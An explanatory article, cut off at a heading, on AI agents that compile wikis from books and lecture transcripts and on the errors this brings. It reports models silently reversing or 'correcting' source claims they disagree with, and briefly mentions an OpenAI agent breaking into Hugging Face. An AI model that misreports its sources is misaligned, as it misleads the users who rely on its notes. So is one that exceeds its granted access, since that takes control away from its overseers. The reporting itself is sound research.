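# AI agents that build their own knowledge base from books and video transcripts, and the risks of learning from it

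## How an agent builds a knowledge base from books and videos

An AI agent can collect books, articles and video transcripts, write notes on them, and reread those notes to answer questions weeks later. The notes form a knowledge base, usually a folder of linked text files. Some companies were already building such folders at the start of 2026. The practice spread widely that April, after Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, published a short description of his own folder. People were still taking it up in December, when *Build an LLM Wiki from First Principles* (Iusztin, 2026) taught the method through three exercises.

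### Agents, context windows and weights

A large language model only produces text, so developers let it act by connecting it to tools such as a web search, a file editor or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes a common loop in which the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, examines the result, and repeats until it judges the task complete.

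Definitions of "agent" vary. Weber applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves it for AI that plans towards goals and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Agents that build knowledge bases fall between the two definitions. They work in steps and use tools, but human oversight varies from checking every step to checking none.

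A model can draw on information in two places. One is its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that training changes the weights, which usually stay fixed once the model is in use. Reading a book therefore doesn't change an agent's weights unless somebody trains the model further.

The other place is the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Claude Fable 5.2's window holds a million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages, or several ordinary books. However, accuracy and recall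 fall as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. A new conversation also starts with an empty window, so the agent must load the books again or find a shorter record of them.

### Answering from sources and answering from notes

The established way to give a model access to a large collection of documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In Weber's description, software first extracts the text of every document and cuts it into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the software finds the chunks with the closest vectors and puts them in the context window. The language model uses these chunks to write its answer. It plays no part in the search, except in a variant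 called agentic RAG, where an agent decides what to look for.

Either way, the model starts again from the raw text each time, and Karpathy (2026) objects in *LLM Wiki* that it is "rediscovering knowledge from scratch on every question". If an answer depends on five documents, the model has to find and combine the same five pieces of information whenever somebody asks. He proposes that an agent combine the information once, when a source arrives, and store the result as linked pages that can be used to answer later questions. These pages form a compiled wiki, named after the compiler, which translates source code once so that a computer can run it many times.

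Critics replied that an agent looking up wiki pages is still doing retrieval, and that a large wiki will need vector search anyway. Isshiki, a Japanese technology editor, thinks the dispute misses the point, because the aim is an encyclopedia that stays up to date, and anyone can run a vector search over it (*これなら分かる「LLM Wiki」*). Hingey, in *Using Claude to Build an AI Knowledge Base in 30 Minutes*, also sees no conflict between a wiki and retrieval. His team at the software company Salesforce has kept agent-written notes since January 2026, and he treats them as a layer for agents to consult before they open the originals. *Beyond Memory* (2026) adds that people can also read and edit the pages, which outlast any one session or agent.

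The critics are right about the lookup, but RAG and a compiled wiki return different text. RAG gives the model the author's own words, while the wiki gives it a model's account of them, so the wiki can be only as reliable as that account.

### Karpathy's LLM Wiki, step by step

The idea first appeared in Karpathy's *LLM Knowledge Bases*, posted on X on 2 April 2026. At the time, one of his wikis held about 100 articles and 400,000 words. Two days later he released *LLM Wiki*, a fuller version in a text file. He intended readers to paste it into their own agent, which would work out the folder names and page formats with them.

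The design has three layers. The bottom layer is the raw sources, such as articles, papers and images, which the agent may read but never change. The next layer is the wiki, a folder of Markdown files (plain text with simple marks for headings and links). The agent writes the whole wiki, including summaries of single sources, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overview. The third layer is a file of rules, which Karpathy calls the schema. It sets out how pages should look and how the agent should do each task, and the user and the agent revise it together as they learn what suits the subject.

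Hingey prints his rules in full. Each concept note covers one idea in about 1,000 lines or fewer, links to related notes, and ends with its sources. Where a newer source contradicts an older one, the agent describes the current state and tries to keep a reference to the old one. R&D World's *Is Karpathy's viral LLM wiki helpful?* describes a stricter schema that requires a citation for every factual sentence. Small scripts, rather than the agent, enforce these rules by rejecting any page that breaks them.

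Karpathy calls the three operations on the wiki ingest, query and lint. In his example of ingestion, the agent reads a new source, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises other relevant pages, and adds an entry to the log. A single source may affect 10 to 15 pages. For a query, the agent searches for relevant pages, reads them and answers with citations, and the user can have it save a good answer as a new page. Linting, a programmer's term for automatically checking code, here means asking the agent from time to time to look for contradictions, outdated claims and similar faults.

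Two files help the agent navigate its knowledge base. The index lists every page with a link and a one-line summary, and the agent reads it first when a question comes in. The log is a dated record of what the agent has ingested, answered and checked, and the agent only adds to it. Karpathy found the index sufficient for about 100 sources and hundreds of pages, without vector search. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), which presents a research system built on the same principle, warns that indexes may become unwieldy at tens of thousands of pages. In a comment under Karpathy's file, a user with about 7,500 notes on a fleet of servers describes using a keyword and vector index instead.

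In Karpathy's division of labour, the person chooses sources, directs the analysis, asks questions and thinks about what it all means. The model does everything else, and the person rarely edits a page. He argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep is tedious and grows faster than the benefit, whereas a model can update 15 files in one pass. He traces the idea to Vannevar Bush's Memex of 1945, an imagined private store of documents linked by trails, and says Bush never solved the problem of who would maintain it.

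Karpathy's file leaves open how closely the person should supervise the agent. He prefers to ingest one source at a time, reading the summaries, checking the updates and guiding the agent on what to emphasise, but he also allows for ingesting many sources in a batch with less supervision. The file mentions this choice only briefly, but it matters because, with batch ingestion, an answer may depend on a page that only the agent has read. The R&D World writer chose a compromise in which an automatic process adds dated, sourced facts to pages that have already passed review, while new pages and larger changes still go through a partly manual process.

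### One book and one lecture

*WST*, a small open-source program, can process a technical manual in PDF form, such as one on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It converts the file to plain text, cuts the text into chunks, and passes each chunk to a language model on the user's own computer. It prompts the model for exact commands, default settings, thresholds, error messages with their fixes, and procedures in if-then form. One sample procedure says that if a program keeps crashing with exit code 137, the reader should check its resource limits and, if it ran out of memory, raise the limit or examine its memory use.

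*WST* next compares each extracted fact with those already in store, drops near-duplicates using a similarity cut-off of 0.85, and puts the rest in a searchable database. The prompt leaves out theory, history, basic definitions and descriptions of architecture, because the developer estimates that a technical book might be 70% background and 30% specific techniques, and wants only the techniques. Someone who wanted to understand why Kubernetes works as it does would need a different prompt.

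*WST* produces a store of separate facts. A user who wanted linked pages from the same text would give the text to an agent with a schema. For books, Karpathy suggests filing each chapter as one reads, which gradually builds pages on characters, themes and plot threads. A manual would need pages on components and faults instead. Hingey gives an example of a finished page, though his source is a design document for a service that notifies customers about their orders. Claude made three concept notes, two notes on people and eight links from that one document. The note on the service has a two-sentence definition, three numbered steps explaining how a message is sent, links to two related notes and, at the end, a link to the original document.

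An agent needs a text version of a lecture video before it can take notes. *ytk*, another open-source tool, first requests the transcript from YouTube. If that fails, it tries to download the subtitles another way, and if there is only audio, it runs speech recognition on the user's machine. Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes a note with the thesis, a dense summary, key concepts, insights, tags, and a list of key moments with timestamps. *ytk* saves the note as a Markdown file in Obsidian, a note-taking program, and keeps the transcript and any extracted frames linked to the original video. The user can add a remark on why the video seemed worth saving, search for a half-remembered command weeks later, and return to the moment where the lecturer used it. A coding agent can search the same notes. The developer built the tool for people who still watch the video, and presents the notes as a way to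 find things again.

### What users say it gave them and cost them

The fullest account by a regular user is *An LLM wiki changed how I work* by Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies. He began by giving Claude his whole archive since 2020. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script reads them and sorts them into the wiki. After a little over a month, the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. The page on Meta is over 12,000 words long, and he admits it is not much practical use from day to day.

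Newton calls the wiki the most useful thing he tried all year for his desk work. It helped most with a complicated story about an OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. New details came out every few days for weeks, and he would refresh his memory from the wiki's page before writing or going on a podcast. He also opened the original sources to check that the model hadn't made up anything he was about to say. The wiki gives him story ideas too, since it creates pages for new concepts in the news.

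However, Newton says the system needs more or less constant maintenance. Pages grow too long and need cutting, and errors in the code stop one process or another. He found Claude's compressed style almost unreadable, so he had an OpenAI model rewrite much of the system in something like news-agency prose. He thinks the system is too clunky to recommend with confidence. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

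Other users disagree about whether a wiki is worth the work. In *Everyone Should Have a Personal AI Wiki*, Shah (2026) says he now does most of his thinking in his wiki and values it for bringing back articles he had forgotten reading. The R&D World author, whose wiki had about 760 pages after a month, judged the time saved and the time spent to be "roughly a wash" and still had to check facts by hand. These are the impressions of people who enjoy building their own systems, and none of them timed the work with and without the wiki.

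In *Why Your Second Brain is Dead Weight*, Westenberg (2026) doubts that most such archives are worth keeping, because current models can read the public web and a folder of clipped articles adds little. The valuable material is what the web lacks, such as contracts, customer calls and the reasons behind past decisions. The R&D World article partly agrees, and advises against building a knowledge base on subjects the open web covers well, unless one wants to study them in depth. The objection applies less to Newton, who could already find his old articles and wanted to connect them to the week's news.

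### Three meanings of "self-sourced"

An agent can influence what it learns from by choosing its sources, writing text that it later reads, or supplying text for its own training. People often let an agent do only one of these, and each carries a different risk.

Newton and Shah pick their own articles, while Iusztin and Bouchard (2026), in *Turn 10,994 Notes Into Your Agents' Memory*, leave much of that choice to their system. In the first version, a lead agent turned a topic into questions and passed them to other agents, which searched the web and summarised what they found. Three rounds of six queries returned 40 or 50 links, including a lot of noise, so the system ranked the links by how well they matched the topic, fetched the best in full and kept only summaries of the rest. Later versions also search the user's own notes and build a wiki from the results. The risk is that the system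 makes a poor or one-sided selection, which even accurate notes would reproduce.

In a compiled wiki, the agent writes the notes it will later read, even when a person chose each book, so a mistake in how it words a note can spread to its answers and to other notes. One commenter under Karpathy's file asks how to keep repeated rewriting from removing nuance or slowly turning hallucinations into "ground truth". The problem grows when several agents share a store, because one agent's invention can reach all the others. VentureBeat's *Karpathy shares LLM knowledge base architecture that bypasses RAG* reports that Steph Ango, a co-creator of Obsidian, suggests keeping personal notes in one collection, letting agents work in another, and bringing over only what proves useful.

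A further step is to train a model on the notes. Karpathy's post of 2 April raises this only as a possibility. As a wiki grows, he writes, it becomes natural to think of generating training examples from it and fine-tuning a model on them, so that the knowledge is in the weights and doesn't have to be supplied in the context window. leerob's *Synthetic Data* explains that a model can generate only from what it already knows, so training it on its own average output narrows quality towards the mean, a failure known as model collapse. Errors also become harder to remove, because a user can delete a false sentence from a Markdown file but not from a model's weights, where training has spread its influence.

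## What changes between a source and the note made from it

A note is faithful if it conveys what its source conveys, without contradicting it or adding claims the source doesn't support. It can be far shorter than the source and share none of its sentences. For example, the scoring instructions in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a test of how well models understand novels, allow paraphrases, reasonable inferences and points the text clearly implies.

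A note can be faithful to its source and still be false. A faithful note on a book of bad medical advice repeats that advice, and an agent that relies on the note will pass it on, so the choice of sources matters too. A note can also be true but unfaithful, for example if the model corrects an author's wrong date without marking the change. The correction helps a reader who wants the date but misleads one who wants to know what the author claimed.

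A note can misrepresent its source in four ways. Suppose a lecturer says, "Do not restart the database during a backup if you are running version 12." Speech recognition might miss the word "not", so that the transcript recommends a restart. The agent might also omit the warning from a note about backups, invent a detail such as that a restart corrupts the backup file, or drop the qualification and advise against restarting any version of the database during a backup. Speech recognition errors, like errors in reading a scanned page, occur before the agent sees any text, so even a perfect summary would repeat them.

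### Word errors, names and speakers

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. Researchers compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

An hour-long lecture at 150 words a minute has 9,000 words. If its transcript contains 300 substitutions, 100 deletions and 50 insertions, the error rate is 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. This rate counts every error equally, however much it changes the meaning. Most of the errors would do little harm, such as "a" in place of "the". The missing "not" in the database warning and "fifty" for "fifteen" each count as one error too, although the missing "not" reverses the advice.

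*Lost in Transcription* (2026) compared transcripts from seven products, including YouTube, Zoom, Google Meet and Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI. Google Meet did worst, with an average error rate of 31% on fairly clear recordings without background noise. At that rate, the 9,000-word lecture would have about 2,800 errors. The researchers wanted realistic but noticeably bad subtitles for an experiment on viewers, so 31% is an example of how badly a mainstream service can do and isn't typical of all seven.

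Two services with similar error rates can also make very different kinds of mistakes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found this when it tested eleven dictation systems and sorted their errors into faults of recognition, formatting, language handling and the audio connection. When a speaker mixed two languages, for example, choosing one language in the settings made some systems drop the other altogether, while others used the setting only as a guide. Someone who collects bilingual lectures could lose whole sentences this way without any sign of it in the text.

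Wrong names cause particular trouble in a compiled wiki, because the agent files information by name. If a transcript spells a researcher's name two ways, the agent may create two pages for one person, each with only some of the facts. If it confuses two similar names, one page may combine the views of two people.

Transcripts of interviews and panel discussions can also credit words to the wrong person. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested eight systems on 129 office meetings and two dinner parties, using the sound from a single device in the room. A word counted as an error if it was wrong or credited to the wrong person, and each person had to keep the same label from one recording to the next. The best system, which was the researchers' own, had an average error rate of 47%, and the next best had 55%. The recordings were hard, with people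 talking over one another for about 30% of the speech. A lecturer with a microphone is much easier to transcribe, but a lively podcast with four guests poses some of the same difficulties. The paper points out that a misattributed word can give a person somebody else's opinion or promise, while a missing word only leaves a gap in the record.

Even a transcript without errors omits whatever the lecturer showed but didn't say, such as graphs, equations, code and product names on slides. "As you can see, it levels off here" is useless without the graph. A note based on the transcript alone will also lack this material, though saved frames, like those *ytk* keeps, can help.

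Books need a similar conversion. A program that reads scanned pages may confuse "rn" with "m", or a 1 with a lower-case l, and text extraction can run two columns together or scatter the cells of a table. Digital files need cleaning too. In *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had to remove page breaks, end-of-line hyphens and stray line breaks from the extracted text of PDFs that began as Microsoft Word documents.

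### Invented speech

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Recordings with long pauses had more inventions.

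Another early study, *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), found invented sentences in 4 of 16 interview transcripts. In one interview a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a credit for a subtitler who had nothing to do with the recording.

The fault is easiest to measure on recordings without speech, where the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper's large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often stock subtitle phrases or notes of applause. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports the same fault in newer recognisers. On a set of noise recordings, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of the files and FunASR for 29%, compared with 4.5% for a system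 that the researchers had trained to recognise uncertain audio.

These percentages don't apply to a whole lecture, which is mostly speech, but are more relevant to its opening music, applause and silences. Invented text reads as smoothly as the real words around it, so an agent working from the transcript has little reason to doubt it. Switching to another recogniser may not help, because developers trained some alternatives, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts.

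### Summaries of books and talks

Once the agent has a usable text, it has to condense that text into a note. *FABLES* (2024) was an early study of book-length summaries that looked for both unfaithful claims and omissions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is broader and more current. It compares summaries by people with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, videos of academic talks and EU laws. For each of 1,820 samples, three crowd workers received the source and six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

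The workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. People who check notes without reading the original can judge only coherence out of these three qualities.

The published human summaries might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers had 81 people write 120 new ones without AI. With these new summaries, the human advantage grew slightly on every type of source. The faithfulness gap rose from 0.34 to 0.38 points on novels and from 0.29 to 0.32 on talks. Length made a bigger difference. When the researchers used other models as judges, the faithfulness gap on research papers was 0.26 points for the shortest third and 0.57 for the longest.

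Liu and colleagues also used four automatic tools that split each summary into separate claims and looked for support in the source. The score is roughly the share of claims with support. On novels, human summaries averaged 0.84 and the models' summaries 0.77 to 0.79. On talks, people scored 0.80 and models 0.72 to 0.75. Models scored higher on research papers, with 0.72 to 0.75 against 0.69 for people, because the human writers had added background that the papers didn't contain. The human scores recovered once the tools could also search the web, since most of that background was true. The tools make mistakes, particularly with fiction, so the differences between writers are more informative than the scores.

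Telling the models to check their drafts against the source for errors and omissions helped a little, lowering the human summaries' win rate for faithfulness from 68% to 64%. The rate was 65% when the models were instead told to list the main claims before writing. Each summary was also limited to 1,024 tokens, which is very little for a novel. An agent that writes a page for every chapter would have more room and should omit less.

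Famous books present a different problem, because a model can summarise them without being given the text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics. Each model wrote five summaries of each book from the full text, with an instruction to use nothing else, and five from only the title and author. Both models then judged which summary in every pair was more complete.

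Summaries written from the full text usually beat those written from memory, often by a wide margin. But Gemini did better from memory on *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, and summaries from memory also won most of the comparisons on *Ulysses* and some on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete even though it hadn't run out of space. The judges assessed completeness, so this doesn't show which summaries were more faithful. The results also suggest that a famous book is a poor test of an agent's reading, because the agent's training can fill gaps that would remain in a note on an obscure manual.

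People who process books on their own computer often use small models. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) tested one, Llama 3.1 8B, on Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and judged between 79% and 87% of its summary sentences faithful. The share did not fall steadily as the texts got longer. At these rates, a 30-sentence note would contain about four to six unfaithful sentences.

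Some errors are much easier to find than others. *LongNovel* (2026), a set of summaries for testing error detectors, covers eight types, including wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed logic, events in the wrong order, false causes and events that never happened. A reader can catch an invented character by searching the book for the name. A false cause is harder to catch because the people and events may all be real, and only someone who knows the plot will see that one event didn't lead to the other.

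A note with a citation may still be invented. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports on translators who used chatbots to produce Wikipedia articles in other languages. One draft, on the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu found that the page didn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking out bad cases, and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. These were translations rather than notes, but readers of a compiled wiki also rely on page references written by a model.

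### Research findings that grow broader

A summary can claim more than its source without inventing any facts. In one clinical trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took the drug dulaglutide once a week at one of two doses, and it controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, so a reader could take the result as a general recommendation.

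*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares the number of broad conclusions in 4,900 summaries by ten models with the number in the originals. The originals were 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it made a claim about a whole category instead of a specific group, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

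Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

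Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its rate falling from 11% to 4%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Training on human ratings may partly explain the overgeneralisation, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones.

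They recommend Claude for scientific summaries because its conclusions didn't differ significantly from the originals, but this evidence is weaker than it may seem. With a simple prompt, 40 of 100 summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, and the model's overall result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some of these changes are more serious than others. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" makes a finding more general, but scientists often write this way, and few readers would be misled by the tense alone. Dropping a dose or turning a result into advice is more serious. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the broader claims went beyond the text, not whether they were justified. The newest model they tested dates from early 2025, so current rates may differ. The format of a compiled wiki probably adds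 to the risk, because a page that opens with a two-sentence definition, like the ones Hingey's agents write, has little room to say who took part in a study and for how long.

### Claims that the model disputes

Models are also less faithful to sources that contradict what they learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents that differed only in their central claim. One version made a claim that models accept, and the other made a conflicting claim, in both cases as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked for a summary of each and calculated what they call the FaithGap:

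FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

All 22 model versions in the study were faithful to a larger share of the documents they agreed with than of the others, with a gap of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. A model that reported every source as written would have a gap of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It was faithful to about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 67% of the others. Larger versions of a model generally had larger gaps than smaller ones. The gap was close to zero on political and historical questions, where models have no firm answer of their own.

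The models failed to report the claim in different ways, some easier to notice than others. On health, science and social bias, Claude often refused to write a summary, which at least alerts the user. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without warning in 47% of cases. It had done so in only 6% of cases before direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training another model on pairs in which the faithful summary was the better answer halved its gap.

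Real documents produced milder failures. Seven models summarised 328 health misinformation posts, and when simply asked for a summary, they were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of them. Only 2 of 4,592 responses contained reversals, and most of the failures were softer wording, such as "claims" in place of "confirmed". Counting that as unfaithful is strict, because a careful person taking notes on a dubious post might also write "claims". The reversals in the main experiment are much more worrying, but they occurred with artificial documents designed to look authoritative.

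This problem could arise when a knowledge base includes an old textbook, a book that argues against mainstream medicine, or a new result that overturns what the model learned. If the new result is right, the model could "correct" it and make the note both unfaithful and false. An instruction to be faithful raised the typical model's score by 9 points but lowered the scores of 5 of the 15 models. It backfired with one version of Gemma 3 because it banned added opinions, including the separate disclaimers the model had been using to disagree honestly. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim as written and then disagrees in a clearly separate statement. A schema for notes could require the same separation.

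### Facts lost in a compiled wiki

Omissions are hard to notice because a reader of the note has nothing to check. *WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) measured omissions by testing whether a model could answer questions about a set of documents from a wiki based on those documents. The documents came from the RepLiQA collection, for which Monteiro and colleagues had paid people to write about imaginary people, places and events. A model therefore can't know the answers from its training, as it might with a famous book.

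The experiment covered 17 topics, each with 80 documents and 400 questions, for 6,800 questions in all. Llama 3.1 8B answered them on an Apple computer. Claude Sonnet graded each answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (perfect). A human expert also graded 100 of the answers, and 99 of those grades were within one point of Claude's.

Huerta first compared full context, in which the model had all the original documents in its context window, with RAG, which gave it only the five best-matching passages. On a separate set of 30 edited insurance articles, full context scored 4.38 and RAG scored 4.08, largely because the search failed to find the right article for 7.5% of the questions. Full context also started answering sooner, after 0.9 seconds rather than 6.3, because the software had processed the articles beforehand and saved the result.

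With 80 RepLiQA documents, the order reversed. RAG averaged 3.64 and full context 3.47. RAG was ahead on 13 of the 15 topics that fitted in the window, and the other two were tied. The small model now missed text that was in its context. In 557 cases, full context received the lowest grade on a question where RAG received a 4 or 5.

A compiled wiki ought to solve this by leaving less text to search. Huerta had Claude Sonnet compile wikis for every topic without seeing the questions, and asked it to keep 75%, 50% or 25% of the text. It kept far less each time, and the answers were much worse:

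| What the model answered from | Text kept | Mean grade | Answers with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 documents | 100% | 3.46 | 17.3% |
| Wiki, 75% requested | 35.4% | 2.32 | 52.9% |
| Wiki, 50% requested | 12.2% | 2.25 | 57.1% |
| Wiki, 25% requested | 8.2% | 2.14 | 60.3% |
| Passages found by RAG | – | 3.63 | 17.7% |

The original documents averaged almost 900 words. The longest wikis had room for about 300 words on each document, and the other two kinds had room for 100 or fewer. Huerta concludes that the answers failed because the wikis no longer contained the facts, not because the model couldn't find them.

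His remedy, which gives the paper its name, is to compile, evaluate and refine:

1. Claude compiles a wiki without seeing any questions.
2. Llama uses the wiki to answer 80 test questions, one for each document.
3. For every answer with the lowest grade, Claude goes back to the document and extracts the facts that the wiki lacks.
4. Claude compiles the wiki again from the original documents, with an instruction to keep those facts.

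The process repeats until no answer gets the lowest grade or a round brings less than a 10% improvement. Each round starts from the originals, so it avoids the errors that can build up when an agent keeps rewriting its own notes. It takes about 50 minutes and costs one or two dollars.

After one or two rounds, the average grade rose from 2.17 to 3.18, and the share of answers with the lowest grade fell from 55% to 25%. Huerta expresses the gain as the share of the lost quality that the refined wiki recovers:

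recovery = (refined wiki − first wiki) / (original documents − first wiki)

For the topic of local economy, this is (3.24 − 2.16) / (3.48 − 2.16), or 82%. The average over 15 topics was 80%, with individual topics ranging from no recovery to 125%, where the refined wiki beat the originals. As a control, Huerta inserted random passages instead of the missing facts. This raised the average grade by only 0.16, compared with 0.95 for the full method, so the benefit came from identifying the missing facts.

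The 80% is probably too high an estimate for new questions. Huerta graded the refined wikis on the same 80 questions per topic that had guided the refinement, so each wiki got credit for facts he had restored because it had failed those questions. The figure for the original documents comes from all 400 questions. Huerta acknowledges that the restored facts also take up space and can push out others, and the 80 questions would reveal only some of that damage. He suggests using people's real questions to guide the process, and testing on them again would be reasonable where the same questions keep coming up. A fair estimate for other questions would need the 320 that the process never used.

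Huerta describes each question as answerable from its source document, but Monteiro and colleagues report that about 21% of RepLiQA's questions have no answer in their document. They wrote five questions for each document, and Huerta must have used all five, since he had 400 questions for 80 documents. His average grades are therefore harder to interpret, because they include questions the model should have declined to answer. This is unlikely to explain why the number of lowest grades tripled when the model used a wiki instead of the documents.

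The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, and the loss from compiling might be larger with a stronger model. Such a model would probably overlook less in 80 documents and so do better with full context, but it still couldn't find facts that a wiki had left out.

The results apply less directly to a wiki like Karpathy's. In the refinement rounds, Claude wrote a wiki on 80 documents in one go, whereas Karpathy prefers to add one source at a time. His agent could also open the original when a page lacks a fact, provided it notices the omission.

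## Whether stored notes answer questions better than the sources

A compiled wiki that leaves out some facts can still be worth having if it does other things well. Supporters claim that its answers will combine several sources better and be just as accurate on single facts, and that savings over many questions will cover the cost of writing the notes. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, tested all three claims and publicly registered his predictions before scoring any answers. He expected the wiki to combine sources better and recover its cost, but doubted it would be as accurate on single facts, because rewriting papers as wiki pages may lose detail.

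The test used 24 research papers, eight each on AI ethics and law, climate science and precision medicine. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 13 questions about them in two ways. In the RAG version, software searched the papers once per question, by meaning and by keyword, and gave the model the five best passages. For the wiki version, Claude had already written linked pages about the papers. An agent listed the pages, selected which to open and wrote an answer, with a limit of 30 turns. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria, with the names of the two systems hidden.

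The test leaned towards the wiki. Cochran had marked eight of the 13 questions in advance as likely to favour it and only three as likely to favour RAG. The wiki agent also started answering 77 minutes before the registration was complete, which broke his own rule. But he had settled the questions and scoring criteria 43 hours earlier, so he had little opportunity to adjust them to suit the results.

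### Connecting several sources

Searching for passages that resemble the question works when the answer is a fact stated in one place. *Retrieval as Reasoning* argues that this search becomes unreliable when the answer depends on relations between documents, because there may be no passage that closely resembles the question. A wiki page can state those relations in advance.

Four of Cochran's questions tested this most directly. The two judges gave the wiki an average of 9.88 for connecting papers, compared with 3.25 for RAG. The wiki led by only 1.6 points for organising the answer. Cochran had predicted a lead of 2 points, so he calls the first prediction weakly supported.

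Most of that lead disappeared when he changed how RAG searched. Claude split each question into two to five smaller ones, the software ran a search for each, and Claude answered from everything the searches found. For example, a question about how climate scientists and doctors check their models could become one search for each field. This version scored 9.50 for connecting papers, which closed about 94% of the gap, and it scored slightly higher than the wiki for organisation.

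Even the remaining gap is hard to interpret because the answers differed in length. Basic RAG answers averaged 385 words, answers from split questions 604, and answers from the wiki 740. Longer answers have more room for connections, and the methods with longer answers also had higher scores.

Two other comparisons favour the wiki more clearly, but neither is a strong test. Cochran summarises one of them, Bailing Zhang's *LLM-Compiled Wikis for Cross-Institutional Policy Retrieval* (2026), which compared the two systems on 28 questions about the grant policies of Chinese universities. The wiki scored 0.242 and RAG scored 0.095 on citation recall, which measures whether answers cite the evidence they should. Both scores are low, since the maximum is 1. The RAG system used keyword search, which can easily miss a policy worded differently from the question.

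The other is a classroom study, Wright's *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026). Wright put 59 questions about a University of Virginia course to Claude Opus 5 and had GPT-5 mini grade the answers out of 10. On the 14 questions that required material from several pages, answers using the wiki averaged 9.93 and those using RAG averaged 8.14. On the other 45, the wiki's lead was smaller, at 9.96 to 9.33.

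However, the model in the wiki condition received the same pages for every question, and those pages covered every topic in the questions. RAG retrieved only five of 21 chunks and could retrieve the wrong ones. The chunks also seem to have come from the wiki itself, because two failed searches returned pages such as its index and status page. If so, the study compared two ways of delivering the same notes and provides little evidence about whether notes are better than the original lectures and readings.

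### Looking up single facts

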